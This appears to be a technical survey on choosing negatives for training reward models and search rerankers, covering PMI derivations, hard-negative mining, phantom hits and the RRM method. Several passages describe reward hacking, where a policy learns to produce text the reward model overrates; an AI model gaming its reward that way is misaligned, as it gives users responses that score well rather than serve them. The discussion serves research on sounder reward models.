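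Responses that fit several prompts get different scores, but the differences may not match what users want. "Yes" answers many questions, so its PMI is lower than that of "Yes, Canberra is the capital of Australia", even if the user asked for one word. If a developer uses the rejected rather than the chosen responses to other prompts as negatives, general quality affects the score, because the negatives are worse as well as irrelevant. But a model can then partly separate the negatives from the positives without considering the prompt.

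With near-prompt negatives, the denominator becomes the average probability of a response under similar prompts, so whatever those prompts have in common cancels. If the negatives are answers to other questions about boiling eggs, mentioning eggs doesn't raise a response's score, which depends instead on details such as the number of minutes. van den Oord and colleagues observed a similar effect with speech. They trained a model to recognise which later stretch of sound belonged to a recording, then tested how well its internal representation identified speech sounds. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker, presumably because the model could no longer rely on recognising the voice.

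### Mixing the two kinds

A developer would normally add off-prompt negatives to on-prompt ones. If a share λ of the negatives are off-prompt, then

p₋(y|x) = (1 − λ)·p_on(y|x) + λ·p_off(y)

and the ideal score can be written as

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y|x) / p_on(y|x)] − log [(1 − λ) + λ·p_off(y) / p_on(y|x)] + c(x)

The first term is the score from on-prompt negatives alone. The second is a penalty that depends on how common the response is under other prompts, relative to how often it loses under this one. The penalty is the same constant, log(1 − λ), for all responses that hardly ever occur under other prompts, so a mixture keeps them in their on-prompt order. The order can change only where a response is also common under other prompts.

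Stock refusals are common responses to other prompts. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's safe, and labellers usually prefer "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to a specific answer about safes.

| | Stock refusal | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a positive | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability as an on-prompt negative | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Probability as an off-prompt negative | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

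The refusal's lead is the logarithm of its ratio p₊/p₋ divided by the specific answer's ratio:

| Share of negatives that are off-prompt | Ratio for refusal | Ratio for specific answer | Refusal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 | 1.39 |
| Half | 8 | 6.0 | 0.29 |
| 14 in 15 | 6.2 | 44 | −1.97 |
| All | 6 | 3,000 | −6.21 |

With only on-prompt negatives, the model predicts that the refusal beats the specific answer 80% of the time. This falls to 57% when half the negatives are off-prompt, and when the off-prompt share passes about 60%, the specific answer is predicted to win more often. If a developer paired each chosen response with its own rejected response and with the chosen responses to the 14 other prompts in a batch of 15, 14 of every 15 negatives would be off-prompt.

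The labellers' preferences are the same in every row. Most of the change comes from the specific answer, which almost never appears as an off-prompt negative. As off-prompt negatives replace on-prompt ones, its probability as a negative falls from 0.1 to about 0.007, so its ratio rises. The refusal keeps appearing as a negative, often a false one, because a refusal written for another dangerous request would be acceptable here too. The reversal might be welcome if labellers had favoured refusals too much, but the loss doesn't depend on whether they had.

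In search, *Syntriever* (Kim and Baek, 2025) combines the two kinds of negative in a loss that ranks the preferred passage first, the less preferred one second, and all the in-batch passages below both. Kim and Baek note that training only on pairs of relevant passages may accidentally move both closer to irrelevant ones. A reward model trained with this loss would also learn that even a rejected response usually fits its prompt better than a random one. It would still learn to score stock replies lower, because they would still appear among the in-batch negatives.

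### Changing the prompt instead of the response

A developer can also keep the response and replace the prompt. The training pair is then (x, y) against (x′, y), and the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x′, y))

The derivation is the same with prompt and response exchanged. If x′ is a random prompt, the ideal score is log [p(x|y) / p(x)] + d(y), where d(y) is any function of the response alone. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) / p(x) equals p(y|x) / p(y), so the first term is again the PMI. The two methods therefore teach the same measure of fit and differ in whether the arbitrary term depends on the prompt or the response.

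| What differs within a pair | Ideal score with random negatives | What the loss leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| The response | PMI + c(x) | One amount per prompt |
| The prompt | PMI + d(y) | One amount per response |
| Each in turn (symmetric loss) | PMI + constant | One constant overall |

The free term matters more in the second row because best-of-N selection compares responses to one prompt, so c(x) cancels but d(y) does not. A model trained only on changed prompts could rank any response above any other. It also needs on-prompt pairs to determine the part of the score that depends only on the response.

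A symmetric loss contains both kinds of comparison, so the score must equal both PMI + c(x) and PMI + d(y). This is possible for all prompts and responses only if c and d are the same constant. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (Zhang, Wada and colleagues, 2023) proves this for the symmetric contrastive loss. This loss is common in practice. For example, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, trained OpenAI's embedding models by scoring every text in a batch against every possible partner and averaging the loss over the rows and columns of the resulting table.

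Changed prompts have an advantage in the safe example. When a developer adds them to ordinary on-prompt pairs, the new pairs teach the model that the refusal fits a question about a neighbour's safe better than a question about eggs. None of them compares the refusal with the specific answer, so the refusal can keep its lead of 1.39. With off-prompt responses, the model learns about fit by comparing different texts, and a text that fits many prompts scores lower than one that fits a single prompt. The changed-prompt pairs can still conflict with the on-prompt pairs when several common responses occur under many prompts, and the model then learns a compromise.

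### Losses that fix the offset

The prompt offset disappears if the model judges responses one at a time. A pointwise loss trains the model to classify a single response as a positive or a negative. With equal numbers of each, the ideal score is exactly log p₊(y|x) − log p₋(y|x), so a score of zero means that the response is equally likely to be either. Ma and Collins show that the model must then also learn the correct level for every prompt, and that if it cannot represent those levels, the pointwise loss may converge to the wrong answer where the ranking loss would not.

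Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, keep the comparisons but sometimes present a set with no positive, along with the option "none of these". This also removes the free term. The change made their estimates of the ratio much more accurate but did not improve how well the learned representations performed on other tasks.

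*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) attributes a known problem with DPO to its loss, which depends only on the difference between two responses' scores and does not fix their absolute level. The probability of the chosen response can therefore fall throughout training, as long as that of the rejected response falls faster. A pointwise version of the loss prevented this fall and did better on maths and coding. Fixing the level does not by itself make scores comparable across prompts, because a score of zero is relative to each prompt's own negatives, which may be better for one prompt than for another.

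### Where the ideal score is a poor guide

The derivation assumes unlimited data. In the safe example, the specific answer is an off-prompt negative once in 10,000 draws, so a developer with 5,000 such pairs would probably never see it there. The developer could not tell a probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.000001, although the ideal scores from training on off-prompt negatives alone would differ by 4.6. A model also learns almost nothing more from negatives that it already scores far below the preferred response, because the slope of the loss falls from 0.5 when the two scores are equal to 0.2 at a gap of 1.39 and 0.002 at a gap of 6.2.

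A response that appears only among the positives has an infinite ratio, and training can keep pushing its score up. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, met this kind of instability when they trained policies by estimating the ratio between preferred and non-preferred responses. Their method converges to the distribution of preferred responses without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, although it assumes that the share of preferred responses is the same for every prompt. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, stabilized the method by mixing a share α of positives into the denominator, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/α. Their error bound has one part that depends on how well the model can represent the truth and another that shrinks with the square root of the number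 of examples.

The same formula describes false negatives. If a fixed share of a prompt's negatives were a random sample of its positives, the ratio would have an upper limit, but the ranking of responses would not change. With a share of 10%, the log ratio could not exceed log 10 ≈ 2.3. False negatives from other prompts are unlikely to be a random sample of the positives, since generic replies are overrepresented among them.

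A model may also be unable to represent the ideal score. For a dual encoder with vectors of d numbers, *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a proof that the dot product cannot reproduce the PMI exactly if the table of PMI values has a rank above d + 1 (the rank measures how many independent patterns the table contains). This limit doesn't apply to reward models, which process the prompt and response together, but no finite model can fit every scoring function. When reducing one error increases another, the proportions of negatives determine which errors add more to the loss. A large share of off-prompt negatives could then make the model worse at ranking two specific answers, even though their ideal order stays the same.

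The ideal score is also undefined for responses that are neither positives nor negatives in training. Ma and Collins assume that every possible response has some chance of being a negative, and Ryu and colleagues prove their result only where the negatives have some probability. Ordinary preference pairs don't include responses to other prompts, so the ideal score is undefined for those responses. The small models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on such pairs still gave mismatched responses lower scores, which must have come from pretraining and generalisation rather than from comparisons in the data. Adding random off-prompt negatives defines the score for genuine responses to other prompts. But a policy in reinforcement learning can produce text that resembles neither kind of training example, and the theory gives no reason to expect a low score for such text.

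## What did retrieval research find about random, in-batch and hard negatives?

Search researchers found that hard negatives do the most to improve the top few results, which are the ones users see, while random negatives mainly prevent gross errors. Combining the two often worked better than either alone. These results come from dense retrievers, dual encoders that search by comparing vectors. Rerankers are built more like reward models and are usually trained on a handful of hard negatives per query. In a 2024 test of four rerankers, many rankings got worse when the rerankers scored thousands of candidates instead of a hundred, and some completely irrelevant documents ranked near the top.

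### One hard negative per question

Karpukhin and colleagues compared their sources of negatives on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. They measured top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the k highest-scoring passages contains the answer.

| Negatives for each question | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
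| 7 BM25 passages | 50.0% | 63.3% | 74.8% |
| 7 answers to other questions | 42.6% | 63.1% | 78.3% |
| 7 in-batch | 51.1% | 69.1% | 80.8% |
| 31 in-batch | 52.1% | 70.8% | 82.1% |
| 127 in-batch | 55.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% |
| 31 in-batch, plus 1 BM25 passage per question | 65.0% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| 31 in-batch, plus 2 BM25 passages per question | 64.5% | 76.4% | 84.0% |
| 127 in-batch, plus 1 BM25 passage per question | 65.8% | 78.0% | 84.9% |

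In the first three rows, the source of the negatives makes little difference to top-20 accuracy. But the BM25 passages, which share many words with the question, gave the best top-5 accuracy and the worst top-100 accuracy, while answers to other questions did the reverse.

Taking each question's seven negatives from answers to other questions in the same batch, instead of from the whole training set, raised top-5 accuracy by 8.5 points. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that in-batch training helps by producing more pairs to learn from. It is unclear whether this explains the gain, since each question has seven negatives either way.

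The largest gain came from hard negatives. Adding one BM25 passage per question to a batch of 32 raised top-5 accuracy by 12.9 points, whereas quadrupling the batch raised it by only 3.7. With the BM25 passages included, quadrupling the batch added just 0.8 points. Each BM25 passage was also a negative for the other questions in the batch, for which it was close to random, so each question in the batch of 32 had about one hard negative and 62 easy ones. Adding a second BM25 passage per question did not help.

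One hard negative can outweigh many easy ones because the slope of the contrastive loss with respect to a negative's score equals the probability the model assigns to that negative. In the earlier example, where the positive scores 1.2 and the negatives score 0.4, −1 and −2, the slopes are 0.28, 0.07 and 0.03, so the negative at 0.4 accounts for three quarters of the negatives' total.

### Mining negatives with the current model

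BM25 finds passages that are hard for a keyword search, but these may be easy for the model being trained. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, introduced ANCE, a method that uses the model itself to find its negatives.

They justified it with an argument about gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction and size of the change that it makes to the model's parameters. Suppose that training samples a negative d with probability p(d) and multiplies its gradient by 1/(N·p(d)), where N is the number of possible negatives. The average step is then the same however the negatives are sampled. If θ is the current set of parameters, θ* the best one, η the step size and ḡ the average gradient, the expected reduction in the squared distance to θ* is

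2η · ḡ·(θ − θ*) − η² · ‖ḡ‖² − η² · (variance of the weighted gradient)

Only the variance depends on the sampling, and it is smallest when p(d) is proportional to the size of d's gradient. A negative that the model already scores far below the positive has a loss and a gradient close to zero, so sampling that minimizes the variance would almost never pick it.

Random batches consist almost entirely of such negatives. If a query has 100 hard negatives in a collection of 8.8 million passages, about one in 700 batches of 127 random passages will include one of them. Xiong and colleagues measured the share of training negatives that were among the model's 100 highest-scoring passages. The share was zero for in-batch negatives and 15% for BM25 negatives. For ANCE negatives, it began at 63% and rose towards 100%. The gradients from ANCE negatives were also orders of magnitude larger than those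 from in-batch negatives.

ANCE first trains a model on BM25 negatives. It then uses that model to encode the whole collection and retrieve the 200 highest-scoring passages for each training query, and picks a random unlabelled one as the negative. Every training step changes the model, so the stored vectors gradually go out of date. Re-encoding the collection took ten hours on one GPU, too long to repeat at every step, so Xiong and colleagues used half of their GPUs for training and the other half to re-encode the collection with a recent copy of the model. They replaced the stored vectors every 10,000 batches.

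They compared the methods on MS MARCO passages using two measures. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1/rank of the first relevant passage across queries, counting zero if that passage is outside the top ten. Recall is the share of relevant passages that appear in the top 1,000.

| Training negatives | MRR, top 10 | Recall, top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.261 | 0.949 |
| Hardest in the batch | 0.256 | 0.943 |
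| BM25 | 0.299 | 0.928 |
| BM25 and random together | 0.311 | 0.952 |
| BM25 first, then random | 0.280 | 0.948 |
| BM25 first, then ANCE | 0.330 | 0.959 |

Choosing the hardest negative in each batch did not help, presumably because the batches rarely contained a hard one. BM25 negatives improved the top ten results but lowered recall, and adding random negatives restored it. Training order also mattered. A model trained on BM25 negatives and then on random ones lost part of its advantage at the top of the ranking.

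Many of ANCE's remaining errors were near misses. For a query about how long to hold the bow pose in yoga, it ranked a page about how long to hold yoga poses in general above the relevant one. Xiong and colleagues also found results that they considered reasonable but that counted as irrelevant in the test data. If mining selects such passages as negatives, they become false negatives. RocketQA, another early dense retriever, did worse with mined negatives until its developers filtered out the probable false ones.

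In ANCE's theory, the weights 1/(N·p(d)) keep the training objective the same for every sampling scheme. The method omits these weights, so its negatives change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns.

### Total errors and errors at the top

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives*, set out what the two kinds of negative optimise. They count an error whenever an irrelevant passage ranks above a relevant one. If a query has one relevant passage, at rank k, it has k − 1 errors. Random negatives sample these errors evenly, so training on them minimises the total. Negatives from the top K places minimise a capped count:

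errors counted per query = min(k − 1, K)

Suppose one query has its relevant passage at rank 3 and another has its relevant passage at rank 100,001. Moving the second passage up to rank 50,001 removes 50,000 errors, but no user would notice. Moving the first passage up to rank 1 removes only two errors, but it puts the right answer at the top. With random negatives, the second query dominates training. When errors are capped at K = 200 per query, the second query counts as 200 errors both before and after its passage moves, so the move doesn't reduce the error count.

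In real data, errors are about as unevenly spread across queries as in this example. When Zhan and colleagues tested a model trained on random negatives, 0.2% of the queries accounted for 60% of all errors. They then compared several models on MS MARCO passages, with K = 200.

| Training negatives | Total errors | Errors in the top 200 | MRR, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-batch | 679 | 43.2 | 0.264 |
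| Random | 659 | 39.3 | 0.301 |
| BM25 | 2,432 | 46.4 | 0.309 |
| ANCE | 1,448 | 37.3 | 0.338 |
| Mined once, plus in-batch (STAR) | 1,128 | 35.8 | 0.340 |
| STAR, then mined at every step (ADORE) | 1,037 | 34.4 | 0.347 |

The model trained on random negatives made less than half as many total errors as ANCE, which was trained on hard negatives, but it made more errors near the top of the ranking. This is evidence against the view of Xiong and colleagues that hard negatives help mainly by speeding up training. If the two kinds of negatives led to the same result at different speeds, the model trained on random negatives would not have made fewer total errors.

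The advantage of hard negatives also depends on how well the comparison model was trained. Random negatives reached an MRR of 0.261 in the ANCE study and 0.301 in this one, so ANCE's lead over them shrank from 0.069 to 0.037.

Zhan and colleagues proved that the model that is best for the capped count is also best for the total if it leaves no relevant passage with more than K errors. The choice of negatives therefore matters most when a model cannot rank everything well and has to trade one error for another. This agrees with the theory in the previous section, in which the proportions of negatives determine which errors a limited model makes.

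Best-of-N selection keeps only the top-ranked response, and nearly all the candidates are on topic. These candidates are like the passages at the top of a retriever's list, where hard negatives helped most. A very low-ranked passage is like an off-topic response, which a competent policy rarely writes.

### When hard negatives go out of date

As training lowers the scores of hard negatives, other passages replace them at the top of the ranking. If a developer mined the negatives only once, the loss does not include these new passages. Zhan and colleagues show that a model could reach zero training loss on a fixed set of negatives and still rank nearly the whole collection above the relevant passage.

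The researchers tested a milder version of this problem on MS MARCO documents, using a model first trained on BM25 negatives. Even when they mined new negatives every 5,000 steps, the model soon ranked each new set very low. Its ranking quality rose and fell with each refresh and was worse than with random negatives most of the time. When they mined new negatives at every step, quality improved steadily.

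They propose two remedies. The first, STAR, mines hard negatives once and adds a small multiple of the loss from random ones:

loss = loss on hard negatives + α · loss on random negatives, with α much smaller than 1

Until the model learns to rank the hard negatives low, their loss is large and makes up most of the total. After that, their loss shrinks and training becomes more like training on random negatives, which is at least stable. The random negatives are other passages in the batch, so they add almost no computation. STAR took 33 hours on one GPU, while ANCE took 645 hours on four.

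The second remedy, ADORE, keeps the passage vectors fixed and trains only the query encoder. The stored vectors then never go out of date, so the system can search them for the current hardest negatives at every training step. ADORE improved every retriever that Zhan and colleagues tried it on.

In most preference datasets, the rejected responses stay the same throughout training, like negatives mined only once. By analogy with STAR, a small weight on random off-prompt responses might stabilise a reward model whose on-prompt pairs have become easy. This is only a conjecture, because STAR's random negatives came from the collection that the retriever would later search, whereas a policy will rarely produce random off-prompt responses.

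### Why in-batch negatives cost more for a reward model

STAR's random negatives are nearly free only because it trains a dual encoder, which gets all B² scores for a batch of B queries and B passages from 2B runs. A reward model, like any cross-encoder, needs a separate run for each score. With 128 prompts, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Training data | Runs of the reward model | Relative cost |
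|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected responses only | 256 | 1 |
| Plus one off-prompt response per prompt | 384 | 1.5 |
| Plus four off-prompt responses per prompt | 768 | 3 |
| Plus the chosen responses to all other prompts | 16,512 | 64.5 |

A reward model that processes the prompt before the response can compute its internal state for the prompt once and reuse it for several responses. But it still has to process each response again for every prompt it is paired with, and training needs memory for the intermediate results of each run.

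*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of the 2024 mGTE models trained the dual encoder with 16,384 random negatives per query and the reranker with four. Scoring every query with every document in a batch of 16,384 would take about 268 million runs of the reranker.

The retrieval results suggest that most of those runs would be wasted anyway. Random negatives soon produce almost no gradient, and in Karpukhin and colleagues' experiments a larger batch hardly helped once each question had a hard negative. A developer who wants off-prompt negatives for a reward model can sample one or a few per prompt.

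### Choosing negatives for a reranker

A cross-encoder also cannot easily mine its own hard negatives, because it would have to run on the entire collection for every query, so developers usually take them from the retriever's results. *HYRR* (2022), a paper on training rerankers, notes that many projects use the previous stage of the search system to generate training examples for the next. *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024), for example, paired each relevant document with seven negatives from BM25's top 100 results.

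Gao, Dai and Callan (2021), in *Rethink Training of BERT Rerankers in Multi-Stage Retrieval Pipeline*, tested whether it matters which retriever supplies the negatives. They trained rerankers on negatives from the top 100 results of four retrievers, then used each reranker to reorder the top 100 results from every retriever. BM25 was the weakest retriever in this comparison, and HDCT, which uses a language model to weight the words in a keyword index, was the strongest.

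They also compared binary classification, in which the model labels one document at a time as relevant or irrelevant, with the contrastive loss over one relevant document and several negatives. Zhao and colleagues note that binary classification is the usual loss for rerankers. The figures below are mean reciprocal ranks over the top 100, multiplied by 100.

| Loss | Source of training negatives | Reranking BM25 results | Reranking HDCT results |
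|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | BM25 | 37.0 | 29.0 |
| Binary | HDCT | 35.8 | 40.8 |
| Contrastive | BM25 | 39.7 | 40.8 |
| Contrastive | HDCT | 38.1 | 43.4 |

With the binary loss, a reranker trained on BM25's negatives did much worse on the results of the better retriever. Gao and colleagues explain that as a retriever improves, the irrelevant documents it returns have more in common with the relevant ones. A reranker that learned to rely on those common features can no longer distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

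Training on negatives that were too easy for the test lowered the score by 11.9 points, while training on negatives that were harder than necessary lowered it by only 1.2. With the contrastive loss, these drops were 2.6 and 1.6 points. Much of the benefit of the contrastive loss came from using more than one negative. Going from one to three produced a large improvement, and adding more produced smaller ones. A contrastive loss with one negative is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss, so this result is a reason to try several negatives per prompt in reward modelling too.

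The policy supplies candidates to a reward model as a retriever supplies them to a reranker. If rejected responses come from a weak or outdated policy, the reward model may learn to recognise flaws that the current policy no longer has. The reranker results suggest that using these responses would do more harm than using rejected responses from a stronger policy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a stronger policy's rejected responses may be good answers that narrowly lost.

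### Rerankers that get worse with more candidates

Rerankers normally score a hundred or perhaps a thousand candidates. If they judge relevance better than retrievers do, giving them more candidates should improve the results or at least do no harm. Jacob and colleagues tested this with three retrievers, four rerankers and eight datasets, five of them academic and three from businesses, with business topics such as company filings and manufacturing. They capped the irrelevant documents in each dataset at 10,000 and increased the number of reranked candidates to 5,000 or more. They measured recall in the top ten, the share of relevant documents that end up there.

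| Outcome, as a share of all combinations tested | Academic | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking helped for some number of candidates | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| It helped, and was best with the most candidates | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| It helped for some number, but with the most candidates was worse than no reranking | 53.3% | 44.4% |

In about half of the combinations, a reranker that helped on a shorter list made the results on the longest list worse than the retriever's own. The main exception was BM25 on the business datasets, where scoring more candidates kept helping. But BM25 was a weak retriever there, and the best dense retriever by itself found about 1.5 times as many relevant documents.

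Jacob and colleagues examined queries for which recall had fallen and found documents with no apparent connection to the query, which they call phantom hits. One query was about how a molecule binds to a protein called hTRPML2. The retriever ranked a relevant paper on a related protein first and a trial of an exercise programme for older people 3,646th. The reranker moved the trial up to third and the relevant paper down to 35th. These examples show that the errors are real and not just the result of missing labels. They don't show how common phantom hits are, because Jacob and colleagues deliberately chose queries on which the reranker had failed.

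Even a low error rate can push the relevant document far down a long list. If 0.3% of irrelevant documents score above the relevant one, then on average 0.3 do so among 100 candidates, but 15 do among 5,000, which is enough to push the relevant document out of the top ten. This explains why results decline as the list grows, but not why they fall below the retriever's, since the retriever ranks the whole collection and has just as many chances to make a mistake. The rerankers must have been worse than the retrievers at rejecting some of the documents far down the list.

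Jacob and colleagues suspect that the cause is a lack of easy negatives in training. Training only on a retriever's top results exposes a reranker to few unrelated documents. The 2024 version of the paper includes a small piece of supporting evidence. When they randomly removed documents from one dataset, which made the task easier, the retriever seemed to benefit more than the rerankers. But they did not train any rerankers to test the explanation, and the training data for the commercial rerankers are not public. They also suggest that fine-tuning for ranking may have damaged abilities the models already had.

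Whatever causes phantom hits, mining with a retriever can miss them. The exercise trial was a hard negative for the reranker but an easy one for the retriever, which ranked it 3,646th, so sampling from the retriever's top 100 would not have found it.

Reward models trained only on on-prompt pairs may have a similar weakness. The wrong-prompt margins in the *Poolwise* audit were mostly large, which is reassuring about typical off-prompt responses, but an audit with four wrong prompts per response could easily miss rare failures. If one off-topic response in a thousand received a very high score, the average margin would barely change, yet a search over many thousands of responses could still find such a response. Jacob and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that reward hacking can also make best-of-N selection worse when N is large.

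### Do hard negatives still matter with stronger models?

Most of the experiments on dense retrievers date from 2020 and 2021 and used models with just over 100 million parameters. Later models have learned much more about language before they are trained for retrieval, so they might benefit less from well-chosen negatives.

The choice of negatives still matters for retrievers. *Contextual Document Embeddings* (2025) improves dual encoders by putting similar documents in the same batch, which makes the in-batch negatives harder without a separate mining step. Retrievers with seven billion parameters have also improved after developers corrected false negatives in their training data, so errors in mined negatives still affect models of that size. Neither result shows how much worse a modern retriever would perform if it were trained only on random negatives.

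Rerankers have changed more, because a capable language model can rerank without any training for the task. It reads a group of documents in one prompt and writes out their order, a method called listwise reranking. Jacob and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, using overlapping groups of 20 documents. Its recall was substantially higher than that of the trained rerankers and kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 1,000, the most they tried. The model was not trained on any reranking negatives. Its advantage could come from its greater general ability, from comparing documents side by side or from the absence of fine-tuning, and the experiment does not separate these.

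Search agents, which are language models that run many searches to answer one question, now use the same method. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) used open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, without special training, to rerank the results of each search. They reranked at most 50 candidates per search, so the problem with very long lists would not have arisen.

*Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that an agent's answers improved as its listwise reranker received more documents, up to about 30 on one test and 40 on another, then levelled off or got worse. The suggested reason, which is unrelated to negatives, is that the combined text becomes too long for the reranker to handle well.

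These results apply most directly to language models that judge by comparing several responses in one prompt. A pointwise reward model still learns its scores from pairs, as did the trained rerankers that produced phantom hits. A stronger base model may reduce these errors, but GPT-4o mini's success does not show that a fine-tuned model would be free of them.

### How far the comparison with reward models goes

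Mining hard negatives for search needs no new relevance judgements. ANCE treats the unlabelled passages it retrieves as irrelevant, which is usually right because only a few of the millions of passages are relevant to each query. A developer who samples a new response from the policy can't assume it is worse than the one people preferred, because it also answers the prompt and may be better. A person or another model has to judge it, so finding hard on-prompt negatives takes much more work than finding hard passages. However, the developer can usually assume that a random off-prompt response is worse without having it judged.

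A search collection also doesn't change in response to each update of the ranking model, so a phantom hit does harm only if some document in the collection triggers it. Web authors do try to raise their pages' rankings, but the benchmarks leave this out. In reward hacking, a policy can learn to answer every prompt with the kind of text that the reward model overrates, even if no such text appeared in the training data. A low error rate on random responses therefore offers less protection.

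Re-mining reduces this problem in search because a dual encoder can search the whole collection for its current worst mistakes. Reward models have no equivalent collection, since nobody can list all possible responses to a prompt. The closest equivalent is to sample from the policy as it trains, judge the responses the reward model scores highest, and add the bad ones as negatives. This finds errors the policy has already reached, but not those it may reach later.

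The last difference is that relevance labels are coarser than preference labels. A passage that contains the answer usually counts as relevant even if it is badly written or too long, and many retrieval datasets make no finer distinction. *Every Clause Counts* (2026) shows that rerankers may learn little about anything else. It tested them on queries with an added condition, such as the document's intended audience, format or length, and measured how far the ranking changed in the right direction. On this measure, the strongest earlier open reranker averaged 14.5 and GPT-4o averaged 33.5, while a new system that uses separate questions to check each condition scored 50.9. Without the added conditions, the new system and GPT-4o ranked documents almost equally well, scoring 82.9 and 83.8 on a standard measure of ranking quality.

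GPT-4o did worst on audience (7.4) and length (10.2), which often determine the response a person prefers. Retrieval datasets seldom compare two relevant texts, so the retrieval experiments are better evidence about whether a reward model will reject a response that misses the task than about whether it will choose the better of two that complete it.

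## What happens when reward models are trained on responses to other prompts?

In experiments by three research groups, adding responses to other prompts to ordinary preference pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench by zero to five points. In the largest of these experiments, the reward model also selected much shorter responses. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the mismatched responses themselves, because the method also changes the size and difficulty of the training set. A fourth group trained reward models on mismatched text alone, without human preferences. These models learned something useful, but most scored far below the best models trained on preferences.

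### The argument behind RRM

Liu and colleagues assume that a preference between two responses can have two causes. One is the contextual signal, which is how much better one response answers the prompt. The other is the artifact, which is any difference between the responses that doesn't involve the prompt, such as a difference in length. They want a reward model whose scores depend only on the contextual signal.

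Ordinary preference pairs provably can't always show why one response is preferred to another. If the better response is always the longer one, for example, length and quality explain the labels equally well. Adding responses written for other prompts breaks this link, so length no longer predicts which response wins. For a prompt about soft-boiled eggs, an answer about eggs beats an account of the Peace of Westphalia whether it is the longer or the shorter of the two.

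The argument assumes that the signal and the artifact together capture everything about the prompt and responses that affects the label, and that the statistical patterns in the data match the assumed causes exactly. It also assumes, more debatably, that no quality of a response should count independently of the prompt. Factual accuracy and good grammar are desirable under almost any prompt, yet under this assumption they are partly artifacts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem for safety, and suggest using a separate safety model to remove new examples in which an unsafe response wins.

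They also claim that training on the enlarged dataset removes the artifact's influence completely. This is too strong, because the original pairs remain in the data with their original labels. Suppose a model learns to prefer whichever response is on topic, to prefer the longer one if both are, and to call a tie if neither is. This rule fits the new examples perfectly and still favours length whenever both responses are on topic, as they nearly always are in best-of-N selection. The new examples make a simple preference for length less useful during training, but they don't prevent the model from learning one that applies only when both responses are on topic.

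### From 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million examples

Liu and colleagues started with about 700,000 pairs from a combination of eight public datasets. To each prompt's own two responses, they added the chosen and rejected responses from two other examples drawn at random. Six responses can form 15 pairs, which they labelled by three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
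- If only one belongs to the prompt, that response wins, even if it was the rejected one.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie, and the model should give each a probability of one half.

One of the 15 pairs is the original. Of the 14 new ones, eight have a winner and six are ties. In the egg example, "That depends on taste. Keep an eye on the pan" still loses to "About six minutes", but it beats all four responses from the other examples. The rule treats rejected responses as acceptable answers because a language model usually wrote them for that prompt.

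This would have produced almost ten million new examples, and Liu and colleagues expected most of them to be too easy to teach the model much. They took a random half and scored each example with an ordinary reward model already trained on the original pairs. They kept an example only if the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label, which meant 0.8 or less for the winner or, in a tie, at least 0.7 for one of the responses. Adding these to the original pairs gave a training set of 2.4 million examples.

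About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million sampled examples therefore remained. About 2.8 million had a winner, so the ordinary model must already have predicted the winner correctly and with confidence in at least 1.1 million of those.

The filter is a form of hard-negative mining because it selects examples that the current model gets wrong, though it may also select examples with wrong labels. It also changes the balance of lengths. In the original data, the chosen response was the longer one in around 60% of pairs. In the final data, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. Random mixing alone would have made the lengths about equal. The filter probably caused the remaining difference, because a model that favours long responses makes most of its mistakes when the on-topic response is short and the off-topic one is long.

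### How RRM changed the reward model and the policies

Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise ranking model, based on Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on each dataset. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% with the original pairs to 84.15% with the enlarged set. Most of the gain came from the Chat Hard category, which rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. In many Chat Hard items, the wrong answer responds to a slightly different instruction, which is the kind of error that RRM's new examples train the model to reject. Safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, while Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and coding, which would explain why Reasoning didn't improve but not why it fell.

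They then used both reward models to select responses from the 9B Gemma 2 chat model and to choose the best and worst of five responses for DPO training. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 results, with average length in characters.

| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
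| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

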